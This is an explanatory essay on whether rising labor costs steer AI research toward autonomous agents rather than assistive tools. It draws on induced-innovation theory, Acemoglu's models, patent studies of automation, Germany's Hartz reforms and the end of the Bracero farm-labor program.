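# Do Labor Costs Push AI Research Toward Autonomous Agents Rather Than Tools?

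## What is the difference between an AI agent and an AI tool, and where do labor costs come in?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, acting on software or the physical world. An AI tool helps a person do a task while the person stays in control. Developers build both, often from the same underlying model, and labor costs may influence how much effort they put into each. Economists have long argued that inventors work hardest at saving whatever input has become expensive, a theory called induced innovation. If the theory applies to AI, high labor costs should draw developers toward systems that do whole tasks and away from systems that help people do them.

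### Who directs the work and who carries it out

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers apply it to a system that only calls another program, to one that pursues a goal over many steps, and to one that changes its behavior over time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes that a language model directs its own steps. "Tool" is ambiguous too, because programmers also use it for any function an agent can call, such as a web search, and a system that "uses tools" in that sense can still be an agent.

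One way to tell an AI tool from an AI agent is to ask who directs the work and who carries it out. Suppose an online shop's checkout charges some customers sales tax twice. If a programmer looks for the bug herself, pastes suspicious code into a chatbot, reads the suggestions, edits the file and runs the tests, she is using the model as a tool. She could instead give the complaint to a coding agent built on the same model, which reproduces the error, finds the faulty file, rewrites it, runs the tests and submits the fix while she does something else.

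There is a lot of room between those two arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide it into five levels, according to the role that remains for the user. For the tax bug, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Programmer's role | How the bug gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the work and edits the code; the software offers suggestions. |
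| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. She might keep the diagnosis and leave the tests to the software, and she can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The software plans and does the work, and asks for her views along the way. She comments but does not edit. |
| 4 | Approver | The software stops only for a password, an obstacle it cannot get past, or her sign-off on a consequential step. |
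| 5 | Observer | The software does everything. She can read the log or switch it off. |

Autonomy is how much of a task a system completes without a person directing or checking it, so it is a matter of degree. A system is clearly a tool when its user is an operator and clearly an agent when its user is an observer, but the labels are less useful for the levels in between. Feng and colleagues call the systems at all five levels agents, and they put OpenAI's Operator, an early agent product, only at level 2. They also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak model can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, narrow task.

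In practice, an agent's level of autonomy depends on the model's training, the software around the model, and the user. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that runs the model, without running the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, as they had moved from approving each action to watching and intervening.

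A product widely called an agent can still leave much of the direction to a person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model classified the decisions in those sessions as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. These averages probably understate how autonomous coding agents are overall, because the sample excludes the substantial share of use in which nobody is at the keyboard.

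### Jobs as bundles of tasks

To study how AI tools and agents affect labor, economists break production into tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and each task can go to a worker or a machine, depending on which does it better or more cheaply. An insurance claims handler, for example, reads the claim, checks the policy, phones the customer, estimates the damage, decides what to pay and writes the letter. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early estimate of the work that language models could affect, used this method and found hardly any occupations in which AI tools could do nearly all the work. Models have improved enormously since then, so that finding may no longer hold, but the method is still standard.

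An automating technology moves a task from workers to machines, whereas an augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the example of an electric cable stripper, which augments an electrician who used to strip cable by hand, and a robot that installs the cable, which automates the task. They also distinguish technologies that create new tasks, as fiber optics and ethernet did when buildings began to need cabling that nobody had installed before. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the creation of new human tasks the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the preceding three decades largely to stronger displacement and weaker reinstatement, together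 with slower productivity growth.

Technology that augments workers does not always raise their pay. If the price of cable installation falls faster than each electrician's output rises, electricians' wages fall. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only technology that creates new tasks unambiguously "pro-worker". Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will be pro-worker.

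Whether a technology counts as automation or augmentation also depends on how narrowly tasks are defined, because automating one task can augment the person doing the job. Acemoglu and colleagues class the word processor as automation, yet screenwriters welcomed it because it saved them hours and left the storytelling to them. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to ask what happens to expertise. Ride-hailing may keep the driver but remove the need for expertise, whereas accounting software removes supporting tasks and leaves the expertise in place.

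### A tool can replace workers and an agent need not

The distinction between agents and tools only loosely matches the distinction between technology that automates work and technology that augments workers, since a tool can also eliminate jobs. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week and each handler settles 100, so it needs ten handlers. If a tool raises each handler's output to 125, the insurer needs only eight, even though a person still decides every claim. It then cuts two jobs unless faster processing brings in more business. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that technology can reduce employment by making workers more efficient when firms have little room to expand output.

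Sometimes a tool does nearly all the work. In an experiment that Autor reproduces, Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of their occupations. The average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and grades rose. The professionals decided what to submit, so ChatGPT was a tool by the test of control. Yet 33% of those with access said they handed in its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they spent only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this pointed to ChatGPT displacing workers or augmenting them.

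Acemoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that watches an aircraft mechanic's work through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and gives instructions for each step. The mechanic does all the physical work. American aircraft mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, largely for their expertise, which an airline with such a system would have no reason to keep paying for. Someone might still call the system a tool because it keeps a human in the loop.

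Agents can also do work that no employer was paying for. Anthropic's report on coding expertise gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. Many law firms would never have hired a programmer for that, and in those cases the agent doesn't replace anyone's work. People outside software occupations do such jobs fairly well. Of their sessions that produced code, 29% ended in success that the transcript could confirm, for instance with passing tests, compared with 34% for people in software occupations.

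The degree of autonomy still affects who gains. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems to experts. They compare autonomous AI, which can do routine work or give advice, with AI that technology or regulation limits to giving advice. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can hand routine work to it. AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get help with hard problems without having to compete with AI for routine work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that computing is plentiful compared with human time. Even in this model, AI that can only advise competes with human experts for advisory work, so a tool also displaces some labor.

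### The argument from labor costs

The claim that costly labor steers AI research toward agents is really a chain of four claims:

1. High wages make labor-replacing products worth more to buyers.
2. Developers respond to that value when they choose what to invent.
3. Agents replace more labor than tools do.
4. AI research therefore shifts toward agents.

The third claim matters more than it seems to, because high wages also make tools more valuable. Suppose a job takes a worker ten hours. A tool cuts that to seven, while an agent cuts it to two, which someone spends instructing the agent and checking the result. Ignoring computing costs and errors, the tool saves $90 and the agent $240 at a wage of $30 an hour. At $150 an hour, they save $450 and $1,200, so the agent's advantage grows from $150 to $750. But if instructing and checking the agent takes eight hours, it saves only two hours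 to the tool's three, and higher wages increase the tool's advantage instead. Expensive labor therefore favors whichever product saves more human time after subtracting the time people spend instructing, checking and correcting it.

That calculation also assumes that somebody does the checking. People often accept a machine's output without examining it closely enough, which psychologists call "automation bias". An economist could take the same phrase to mean that innovation favors replacing workers more than is best for society. The two ideas are unrelated, and calling the first "over-reliance" and the second "bias toward automation" avoids confusing them.

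Adopting a technology is also different from inventing one. If a supermarket responds to a higher minimum wage by ordering checkout kiosks, it has adopted a technology. Labor costs have affected invention only if the kiosk maker then spends more on designing better kiosks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) works out when a firm should give a task to an AI agent instead of an employee, based on wages, the cost of running the AI, and the risks of unreliable output, broken rules and a damaged reputation. It takes the technology as given, so it covers only adoption. The use of agents can also grow without much new invention. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic saw no jumps when new models came out, and concluded that existing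 models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. A rise in the use of agents is therefore weak evidence that research has changed direction.

The first claim, about value to buyers, is the easiest to believe. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that firms often bill top lawyers at more than $1,000 an hour, and sees this as an immense incentive to use AI wherever possible. One could test the claim by comparing what buyers facing different wages pay for similar software, or how readily they adopt it.

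It is harder to tell whether developers respond to labor costs, and economic theory predicts that they will only under certain conditions. Testing this requires data on patents, product launches or research budgets. It also requires wage changes that the technology did not cause, such as those from a new minimum wage, because automation also affects wages.

The right way to test whether agents replace more labor than tools is to give the same work to an agent with a human checker and to a worker with a tool, then count all the human hours each requires, including those spent on repairs. In Tawil's example, one employee overseeing four checkout kiosks replaces four cashiers, which shows that automation can save a lot of labor even when it still needs oversight. But watching four kiosks is easy, while checking a legal brief or a large change to a program may take nearly as much skill as writing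 it.

The last step, from products to research, has received the least attention. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that economic models treat the direction of technology as an aggregate choice determined by input prices or policy, and seldom include the benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms that guide AI researchers' daily work. Feng and colleagues suspect that agent research concentrates on automating tasks partly because these benchmarks mostly score whether a system finishes a task alone. Counting papers about agents could not separate the influence of benchmarks from that of wages. Stronger evidence for the influence of wages would be more research effort on high-wage occupations than on low-wage ones whose tasks are about as hard to automate.

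## When does theory say expensive labor leads to labor-replacing inventions?

The British economist John Hicks proposed the theory of induced innovation in a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932). A change in the relative prices of factors of production, such as labor, land or capital, he wrote, spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He left it unclear whether he meant new inventions or a switch to machines that already existed. Forty years later, in *Los resortes del crecimiento económico*, Hicks wrote that he had moved away from the chapter's basic ideas, although other economists were still building on them.

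The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because American labor was scarce and expensive. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) summarizes a similar argument that Robert Allen later made about the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, a British invention, spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, but much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and it saved less money.

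*The Role of Demand and Supply* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) reviews the debate over Habakkuk's claim. One critic pointed out that Habakkuk never clearly separated using more machines from inventing better ones. Others thought American industry owed its lead to cheap natural resources.

### Why would a firm care which cost it cuts?

The economist W. E. G. Salter thought Hicks's reasoning was wrong. In his view, a competitive firm hires each input until the last unit earns just what it costs. No input is then more expensive than any other relative to what it earns, so the firm has no special reason to save labor. "When labour costs rise, any advance that reduces total cost is welcome," Salter wrote, in a passage that Thirtle and Ruttan quote. He thought it irrelevant whether the advance saved labor or capital.

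Wages can affect what firms invent even though, as Salter argued, firms care only about total cost. Suppose an insurer spends $70 on labor and $30 on computing to settle a claim, and can afford only one of two research projects that cost the same. The first would cut the labor per claim by 10%, saving $7. The second would cut the computing by 30%, saving $9, so the insurer picks the second. If wages then rise by half, labor costs $105 per claim and the first project would save $10.50, so the insurer picks the first instead.

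This works only if the insurer can choose between projects that save different inputs. Salter's framework had no such choice, because he counted every design that existing science could produce as already available. Kennedy and Ahmad each added one in the 1960s. Kennedy assumed a frontier of possible inventions, along which faster progress in saving labor means slower progress in saving capital. The firm picks the point that cuts its unit cost the most, weighting each saving by that input's share of total cost. Ahmad described a menu of techniques that a firm expects it could develop with a given amount of skill and time. When wages rise, the firm first uses more machines per worker with its existing technique. Later it develops a different technique from the menu that suits the new prices.

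In Ahmad's model, the firm responds to the price of labor, while in Kennedy's it responds to labor's share of costs, which can fall when wages rise. For example, if wages go up by 10% and a firm cuts its staff by 20%, its payroll shrinks by 12%. Binswanger's later model, in which research costs money, is closer to Kennedy's. The firm's choice depends on how much it expects to spend on an input in total over the coming years and on how productive research into saving that input is. An AI developer choosing between an agent for lawyers and an agent for call centers should therefore compare the two payrolls and the difficulty of automating each job, rather than hourly wages alone.

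Ahmad warned that the menu of possible inventions might lean toward saving one input, whatever the prices. If language models make agents easier to build than good tools, developers will build agents even where wages are low. Critics also complained that Kennedy had only replaced unexplained inventions with an unexplained frontier. The philosopher Jon Elster asked how an entrepreneur was supposed to find this frontier, let alone the best point on it. That seems a fair question about AI developers too, since they often don't know what their next model will be able to do.

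### When scarce labor speeds invention and when it slows it

Kennedy's and Ahmad's menus explain which kind of invention a firm chooses, but not whether costly labor leads to more invention or less. There are good reasons to expect less. Scarce labor means fewer workers to use a new technology, and high wages cut into the profits that would pay for it. A company that charges $50 a month for each programmer who uses its coding assistant will sell fewer subscriptions if its customers employ fewer programmers.

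Acemoglu works out which effect is stronger. He writes the economy's output as Y(L, Z, θ), where L is the amount of labor, Z is all other inputs, such as land and machines, and θ (theta) measures how advanced the technology is. In the main version of the model, one developer creates the technology at a cost C(θ) and sells it to many firms. The developer's earnings are proportional to output, so it raises θ until raising it further would cost as much as it brings in.

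Now suppose L falls. The developer does more research if the fall makes a further step in θ more valuable, and less if it makes that step less valuable. Which of these happens depends on the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²Y/∂L∂θ, which measures how an extra worker changes the value of better technology. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, it also measures how better technology changes labor's marginal product, the output that one more worker adds.

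If the cross-derivative is positive, better technology makes an additional worker more productive, and Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labor complementary. Labor scarcity then slows invention, because better technology is less valuable with fewer workers. Scarcity speeds up invention only when the technology is strongly labor saving, meaning that the cross-derivative is negative and better technology lowers what an additional worker adds.

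Two simple formulas show the difference when labor falls from 100 workers to 64. In the first, technology multiplies what workers produce, as a good AI tool might. In the second, each unit of technology does the work of one person, as an ideal agent would.

| | Y = θ√L | Y = √(L + θ), starting at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per unit of θ | √L | 1 / (2√(L + θ)) |
| Gain with 100 workers | 10 | 0.05 |
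| Gain with 64 workers | 8 | 0.0625 |
| Effect of θ on labor's marginal product | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Effect of scarce labor on invention | Slows it | Speeds it |

If wages equal labor's marginal product and technology has not yet adjusted, wages rise by 25% in both economies. In the second economy, a unit of technology replaces one worker, so its value rises with the wage, also by 25%. In the first, employers pay 25% more to 36% fewer people, so total payroll falls by 20%, and the value of a better tool falls by the same percentage. A tool that saves three hours on a ten-hour job is still worth more per job when wages are high, but people do fewer of those jobs.

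The first formula is a simple case of the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use constantly. Technology is always strongly labor complementary under that function, so anyone who assumes it rules out Habakkuk's claim before looking at any evidence. Acemoglu finds that technology is also strongly labor complementary in most standard models of economic growth, but he considers what happens in practice an open question.

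Real tools and agents may not match these formulas. A tool can be strongly labor saving if something other than labor limits output. When an insurer has only 1,000 claims a week to settle, a tool that lets each handler settle more of them makes an extra handler less useful. In Acemoglu's analysis, if doubling labor and capital doubles output, technology that multiplies each worker's effort is strongly labor saving when the ratio of labor income to capital income is below (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace labor with capital. If workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital 40%, the ratio is 1.5, and σ has to be below 0.4. Such a tool is strongly labor saving when capital is a poor replacement for workers, because the extra effort then has too little capital to work with.

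An agent is not always strongly labor saving. If output were L + θ, an extra worker would add one unit regardless of the number of agents, and labor scarcity would not change the gain from technology. The square root in the second formula represents another limit, such as land or the number of customers, that makes each additional worker or agent less useful than the last. An agent that needs a skilled person to direct and check it could also raise the value of such people, at least until it needs them less.

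In a multi-period version of Acemoglu's model, replacing workers with machines lowers labor's marginal product today but adds to the knowledge that raises output and wages later. This is how Acemoglu reconciles labor-saving inventions with the long-run rise in wages that technology has caused.

The theory also applies when a law raises wages, provided that firms still hire fewer people at a higher wage once technology has adjusted. In Acemoglu's example, where the market wage is 4, a minimum wage of 5 cuts employment by almost half. It also raises θ, a measure of how far technology has shifted tasks from workers to machines, from 0.75 to 0.80.

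### Who pays for the technology

Acemoglu's result does not hold if competitive firms choose technology for themselves and nobody else benefits from their choices. Each firm then already uses the technology that gives it the most output after costs. When labor becomes scarce, a firm may switch to a more mechanized technique, but that technique would have reduced its output after costs before the scarcity.

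In Habakkuk's comparison of American and British factories, the American ones may well have installed more machinery because labor was scarce. British factories could have bought the same machinery but chose not to, which in a fully competitive economy implies that it would have made them less productive after costs. For this reason, Acemoglu declines to call the American machinery a technological advance, though it was a sensible adjustment to the labor shortage.

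Scarcity can bring a real advance in two other situations. In the first, a firm's improvements spread knowledge that other firms can use for free. In the second, which is the main case in his paper, a developer sells technology to many firms for more than it costs to supply. In both, the economy starts with less technology than would maximize output, because whoever pays for an improvement collects only part of its value. If a shortage of workers then leads to more research, output is higher than it would have been with the same workers and the old technology.

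AI research looks much more like the second situation, since a few developers sell models to very many firms. An insurer that sets up a purchased model to handle its own claims is closer to the competitive case. When wages rise, the insurer may hand more work to agents, but this is adoption, which affects AI research only by changing how much the insurer is willing to pay the developer.

### More invention, or a different kind

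Much of this literature conflates whether costly labor changes how much people invent with whether it changes what they invent. Chipman (1970), in *Induced Technical Change and Patterns of International Trade*, already separated work on the "induced intensity" of technical change from work on its "induced direction".

Acemoglu's result on the direction of invention is more general than his result on its pace. When labor becomes scarcer, technology always changes in a way that lowers labor's marginal product for any given number of workers. The two formulas above illustrate this if reaching a level θ costs θ²/2. Invention slows in the first economy, where the developer responds to the fall in labor by choosing a θ of 8 instead of 10. The marginal product of the 64 remaining workers is then 0.5, when it would have been 0.625 with the old technology. Invention speeds up in the second economy,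 where the developer raises θ from about 0.05 to about 0.06, but this also makes an additional worker slightly less valuable.

So expensive labor could push AI research toward agents while reducing the total amount of research. For example, a company with 60 researchers working on tools and 40 on agents might go to 45 on each. Acemoglu proves a similar result for an economy with several industries, each with its own technology. Scarce labor speeds up invention in industries where technology is strongly labor saving and slows it in industries where technology is strongly labor complementary.

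That proof assumes that each industry's technology comes from a separate developer. AI agents and AI tools often run on the same model, so research done to meet demand for agents can also improve tools. Higher wages might then increase research on both, and the shift toward agents would show up mainly in research that tools don't need, such as training a model to recover from its own mistakes on long tasks.

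### Choosing task by task

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model is closer to how a firm actually decides between people and machines. The firm can do each task with labor or with machines, and it picks whichever is cheaper. Suppose a claims department has three tasks that each take a worker an hour, and an agent can do them for $10, $30 and $90, including the cost of checking its work. At a wage of $20 an hour, the firm automates only the first task. At $40, it automates the first two, and it automates the third only once the wage passes $90.

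In Zeira's model, firms choose between existing methods. Acemoglu turns it into a theory of invention by adding a developer who pays to extend the range of tasks that machines can do. Automation then lowers labor's marginal product by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, but also raises it by making production cheaper, which makes those tasks more valuable. Acemoglu finds that technology is strongly labor saving if labor's share of income is small or if a further advance costs little. In a version with a fixed input such as land, it is always strongly labor saving.

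This model gives the clearest support of any model here to the idea that high wages favor research on agents. It barely covers tools, since every task goes entirely to a worker or entirely to a machine. A tool fits only if one defines tasks so narrowly that the tool takes over a whole task.

Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, add a choice between two kinds of innovation. Automation replaces low-skill workers and makes high-skill workers more productive, while new products raise the demand for both. As low-skill wages grow, a larger share of innovation goes into automation. In an earlier version of the paper, Hémous and Olsen describe the economy as passing through phases. While low-skill wages are low, there is little automation. When they rise, firms invest more in automation, which slows the later growth of low-skill wages and may even make them fall.

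The finished model reproduces U.S. trends in labor productivity, labor's share of income, and the pay gap between high-skill and low-skill workers. Rising wages could therefore have caused these trends, but the model was fitted to the same data, so the match doesn't prove that they did. For AI, the model implies that developers would turn to agents for a type of work after its wages have risen. But it assumes that machines replace low-skill workers, whereas agents that write software or legal briefs do high-skill work.

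In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), researchers also choose between automating existing tasks and inventing new ones for people to do. Automation in this model partly corrects itself. It lowers the cost of producing with labor, so the next round of automation saves less money and inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain in a brief with the same title that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, so the cost of labor can fall relative to what the economy produces even if nobody takes a pay cut. They call this a powerful force but add that there is no guarantee it is powerful enough.

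If a worker costs $40 per task and an agent costs $30, the agent saves the buyer $10. If widespread automation then lowers the worker's cost to $33, the saving falls to $3, and developers have much less reason to build the next agent. This can happen without any developer intending it, because each takes wages as given while their combined automation pushes wages down. This check on automation works by reducing workers' pay, so it is much weaker where a minimum wage or union contract keeps pay from falling.

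In this model, agents count as automation, and they compete for research money only with products that create new work for people. One such product might be an AI system that helps nurses provide treatments that only doctors provide today. Most AI tools fit neither category, because they speed up tasks people already do. So if agents become less profitable to develop, the model gives no reason to expect more research on ordinary tools.

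The correction can also fail if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the economy then ends up automating every task. Otherwise, the two kinds of innovation settle into a stable balance. For AI agents, the cost of capital is roughly the cost of running them. If the agent's cost in the example falls from $30 to $15 per task while the worker's falls from $40 to $33, the saving from automation grows from $10 to $18, so the incentive to automate gets stronger even though labor has become cheaper.

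## Have higher wages and scarce workers led to more automation inventions?

In machinery and farming, higher wages for low-skill workers or shortages of them led inventors to file more patents for machines that could do their work. The evidence comes mainly from factory equipment since the 1990s and American farms in the 1960s, so nearly all of it concerns manual labor.

Automation affects wages, and an economic boom can raise both wages and patents. Economists therefore look for wage changes that began outside the inventor's business, such as those caused by a new labor law in a country where its customers operate.

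Research on wages and automation follows earlier work on energy prices. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) showed that higher energy prices shift invention toward energy-saving technology. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that carmakers respond to higher fuel prices by patenting more clean technology and less dirty technology. The study used each carmaker's past patents to estimate where it sold cars, because a rise in French fuel prices matters more to a company that sells a lot in France. Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) found that shortages can also redirect invention. When the American Civil War cut cotton exports to England, inventors developed technology that made better use of Indian cotton.

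### Which patents count as automation?

Patents rarely state that an invention replaces workers. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, gives the example of a 1973 American patent for a better mechanical grape harvester. The machine plainly replaces pickers, but the patent's text never uses the words "labor", "job", "task" or "replace".

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) got around this problem by classifying technologies instead of individual patents. Published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, it is the most thorough test so far of whether wages affect automation inventions. Patent offices give every patent one or more technology codes, such as B25J13 for the controls of mechanical manipulators. Hémous and colleagues searched about 268,000 European machinery patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control"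 and "3D printing", and for repeated use of words like "automatic". They then calculated the share of patents with each code that contained at least one of these terms.

The codes with the highest rates, all above 48%, became the automation codes. Any patent in the world with one of those codes then counted as an automation patent. If 60 of the 100 patents under a code mention robots or similar terms, the other 40 count as well, on the theory that they probably describe the same kind of machine in different words. This misclassifies some patents, but the method is still fairly strict. Hémous and colleagues class 9.4% of machinery patents as automation, whereas an earlier method by Mann and Püttmann classifies 29.8% of the same patents that way. Mann and Püttmann counted any device that runs without human intervention, including many elevators and printing machines, while Hémous and colleagues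 wanted only machines that take over tasks from workers.

The classification of automation patents seems to identify machines that replace people. Between 1980 and 1998, routine manual work declined faster in American industries where automation made up a larger share of the patents for the machinery they used. In manufacturing, labor's share of income fell by about 1.3 percentage points more per decade for each additional percentage point of automation in those patents.

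### Whose wages matter to a machine maker?

A company that sells factory robots cares about what its customers pay their workers, because those wages determine how much money a robot saves the customers. Siemens, the largest automation inventor in the study, has customers all over the world. Nobody has data on the wages that each machine maker's customers pay, so Hémous and colleagues estimated those wages.

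Hémous and colleagues looked at where each firm had sought protection for its machinery patents between 1971 and 1994. Patent protection costs money in every country, so a firm usually seeks it only where it expects to sell. For each firm, they averaged manufacturing labor costs across 41 countries, using its mix of patent countries as weights and giving larger economies somewhat more weight. They calculated separate averages for low-skill workers, who had not finished high school, and high-skill workers, who had a college degree.

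Suppose two Japanese firms make packaging machines. Germany has a weight of 30% in the average low-skill wage that one firm's customers pay, and 10% in the average for the other firm. If low-skill wages are the same everywhere and then rise by 10% in Germany, the average rises by 3% for the first firm and 1% for the second. If higher wages encourage automation, the first firm should increase its automation patents by more. A change in Japanese taxes or research subsidies would affect both firms about equally, so it could not explain the difference.

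The study compares the patents that 3,236 firms filed from 1997 to 2011 with wages two years earlier. It includes only inventions for which a firm sought patents in at least two countries, which tend to be the more valuable ones. These firms produced 53.5% of the automation inventions worldwide that met this condition. The median firm filed two automation patents over the whole period, while the top 1% filed at least 194 each.

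### Low-skill wages raise automation and high-skill wages lower it

Hémous and colleagues report their results as elasticities, the percentage change in patents when a wage rises by 1%. They ran each test several ways, so the table gives ranges. The right-hand column uses only wages outside the firm's home market.

| Effect of a 1% rise in | All customers' wages | Foreign customers' wages only |
|---|---|---|
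| Low-skill wages on automation patents | 2.2% to 3.6% | 4.2% to 5.3% |
| High-skill wages on automation patents | −1.6% to −2.8% | −2.9% to −4.5% |
| Low-skill wages on other machinery patents | 0.3% to 1.7% | 1.1% to 1.7% |
| Minimum wage on automation patents | 1.8% to 2.2% | 1.4% to 2.6% |

Hémous and colleagues summarize the effect of low-skill wages on automation patents as an elasticity of 2 to 5. If that held for larger changes, a 10% rise in low-skill wages would lead to between 21% and 61% more automation patents (1.1² is 1.21, and 1.1⁵ is about 1.61). But a 10% rise is much larger than most of the wage changes behind the estimate. After they remove industry-wide trends and differences between firms, low-skill wages typically vary by only about 3%.

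The projection also assumes that high-skill wages stay the same. A rise in high-skill wages reduces automation patents by roughly as much as an equal rise in low-skill wages increases them, because factories need skilled people to program, run and maintain the machines. In one version of the test, the elasticity was 2.72 for low-skill wages and −2.64 for high-skill wages, so if both wages rose by 10%, automation patents would increase by less than 1%. Automation therefore depended on the wages of the workers whom machines replace relative to those of the workers whom machines need, rather than on the overall level of wages. These results don't show whether the same holds for AI that does skilled work.

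Other machinery patents by the same firms, such as those for more reliable or energy-efficient machines, responded much less to low-skill wages. Hémous and colleagues conclude that they did not respond at all, which slightly overstates the evidence. Only one of the nine estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, but several are imprecise. One estimate of 1.7%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5% to 4.9%. The effect on automation patents barely changes when the analysis accounts for how many other machinery patents each firm filed. This is stronger evidence that higher low-skill wages changed the kind of machines firms invented, rather than simply leading them to invent more of everything.

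To check whether the pattern was a coincidence of a few countries' wage trends, Hémous and colleagues randomly gave each country the economic history of another, so that Germany might get Canada's wages, and repeated the analysis 4,000 times. In eight of the nine versions of the main test, the scrambled data produced a low-skill effect as strong as the real one less than 10% of the time. Because a boom in industries that employ many low-skill workers could raise both wages and demand for machines, they also accounted for the size of those industries, and the results hardly changed.

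The response was quick and was strongest after two years, perhaps because firms sped up projects they had already started. It could also grow over time, because firms build on one another's inventions. Hémous and colleagues simulated a case in which high-skill pay was 10% lower relative to low-skill pay throughout the period. Automation's share of machinery patents was 4.3 percentage points higher on average, and more than half of that increase came from firms learning from earlier inventions. The simulation leaves out the effect of the new machines on wages, so they warn against treating it as a prediction.

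### Minimum wages and Germany's Hartz reforms

Some of the reasons wages rise might encourage automation by themselves. Minimum-wage increases are a cleaner case because they affect machine makers mainly by making their customers' workers more expensive. Hémous and colleagues had minimum-wage data for 22 countries. When they considered customers in all markets, a 1% rise in the minimum wage led to about 2% more automation patents. The estimates that use only foreign minimum wages are less certain, and one of the three is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is not very surprising, since most low-skill factory workers earn more than the minimum wage.

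Germany's Hartz reforms, which took effect between 2003 and 2005, pushed labor costs in the other direction. They made it easier to employ temporary workers, subsidized the wages of people who had trouble finding jobs, and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed. Low-skill labor costs stopped growing almost immediately, while high-skill labor costs kept rising. If the theory is right, firms that sell machines to Germany should have become less interested in automation.

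Hémous and colleagues compared foreign firms with more and less German business, leaving out German firms because the reforms could have affected them in other ways. Before the reforms, automation patents had been growing slightly faster at firms with more German business, but this trend reversed after 2005. By 2010, a firm with a German weight of 10% had increased its automation patents by 27% less than a firm with no German business. Other machinery patents did not show this pattern. The gap began to close after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, or the financial crisis may have distorted the later figures.

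A 27% difference is suspiciously large for a firm with only a tenth of its business in Germany. The 2024 manuscript argues that it fits the main results. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world, and with an elasticity of 2.5 that implies a drop of about 31% in automation patents. But this calculation applies to a firm that sells only to Germany. For a firm with a German weight of 10%, the expected drop is about 3%. The reforms may have discouraged automation in ways that wages don't capture, for instance by making it easier to fill vacancies. Something unrelated may also have held back firms that sold to Germany. The episode is therefore decent evidence that cheaper low-skill labor reduces automation research, but it isn't a good basis for estimating the size of the effect.

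### What happened when farms lost their Mexican workers

Starting in 1942, the Bracero program brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts. At its height it supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The U.S. government ended it on December 31, 1964, hoping that American farm workers would get more jobs and better pay.

*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros. If farmers had kept growing the same crops with the same equipment after the braceros left, wages should have risen by about 12% in a state where braceros had made up 30% of the workforce. But wages in the states that lost the most workers grew no faster than in other states, and farms there did not hire more Americans.

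Farmers bought machines instead where suitable ones existed. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers used them until the braceros left. Growers then adopted them very quickly. Nothing similar happened in Ohio, where tomato growers had not lost their workers. Farmers had no comparable machine for most of the other crops that relied on braceros, including lettuce, strawberries and asparagus. Clemens and colleagues tracked output of six such crops, and five had large and lasting declines in the states that had used the most braceros.

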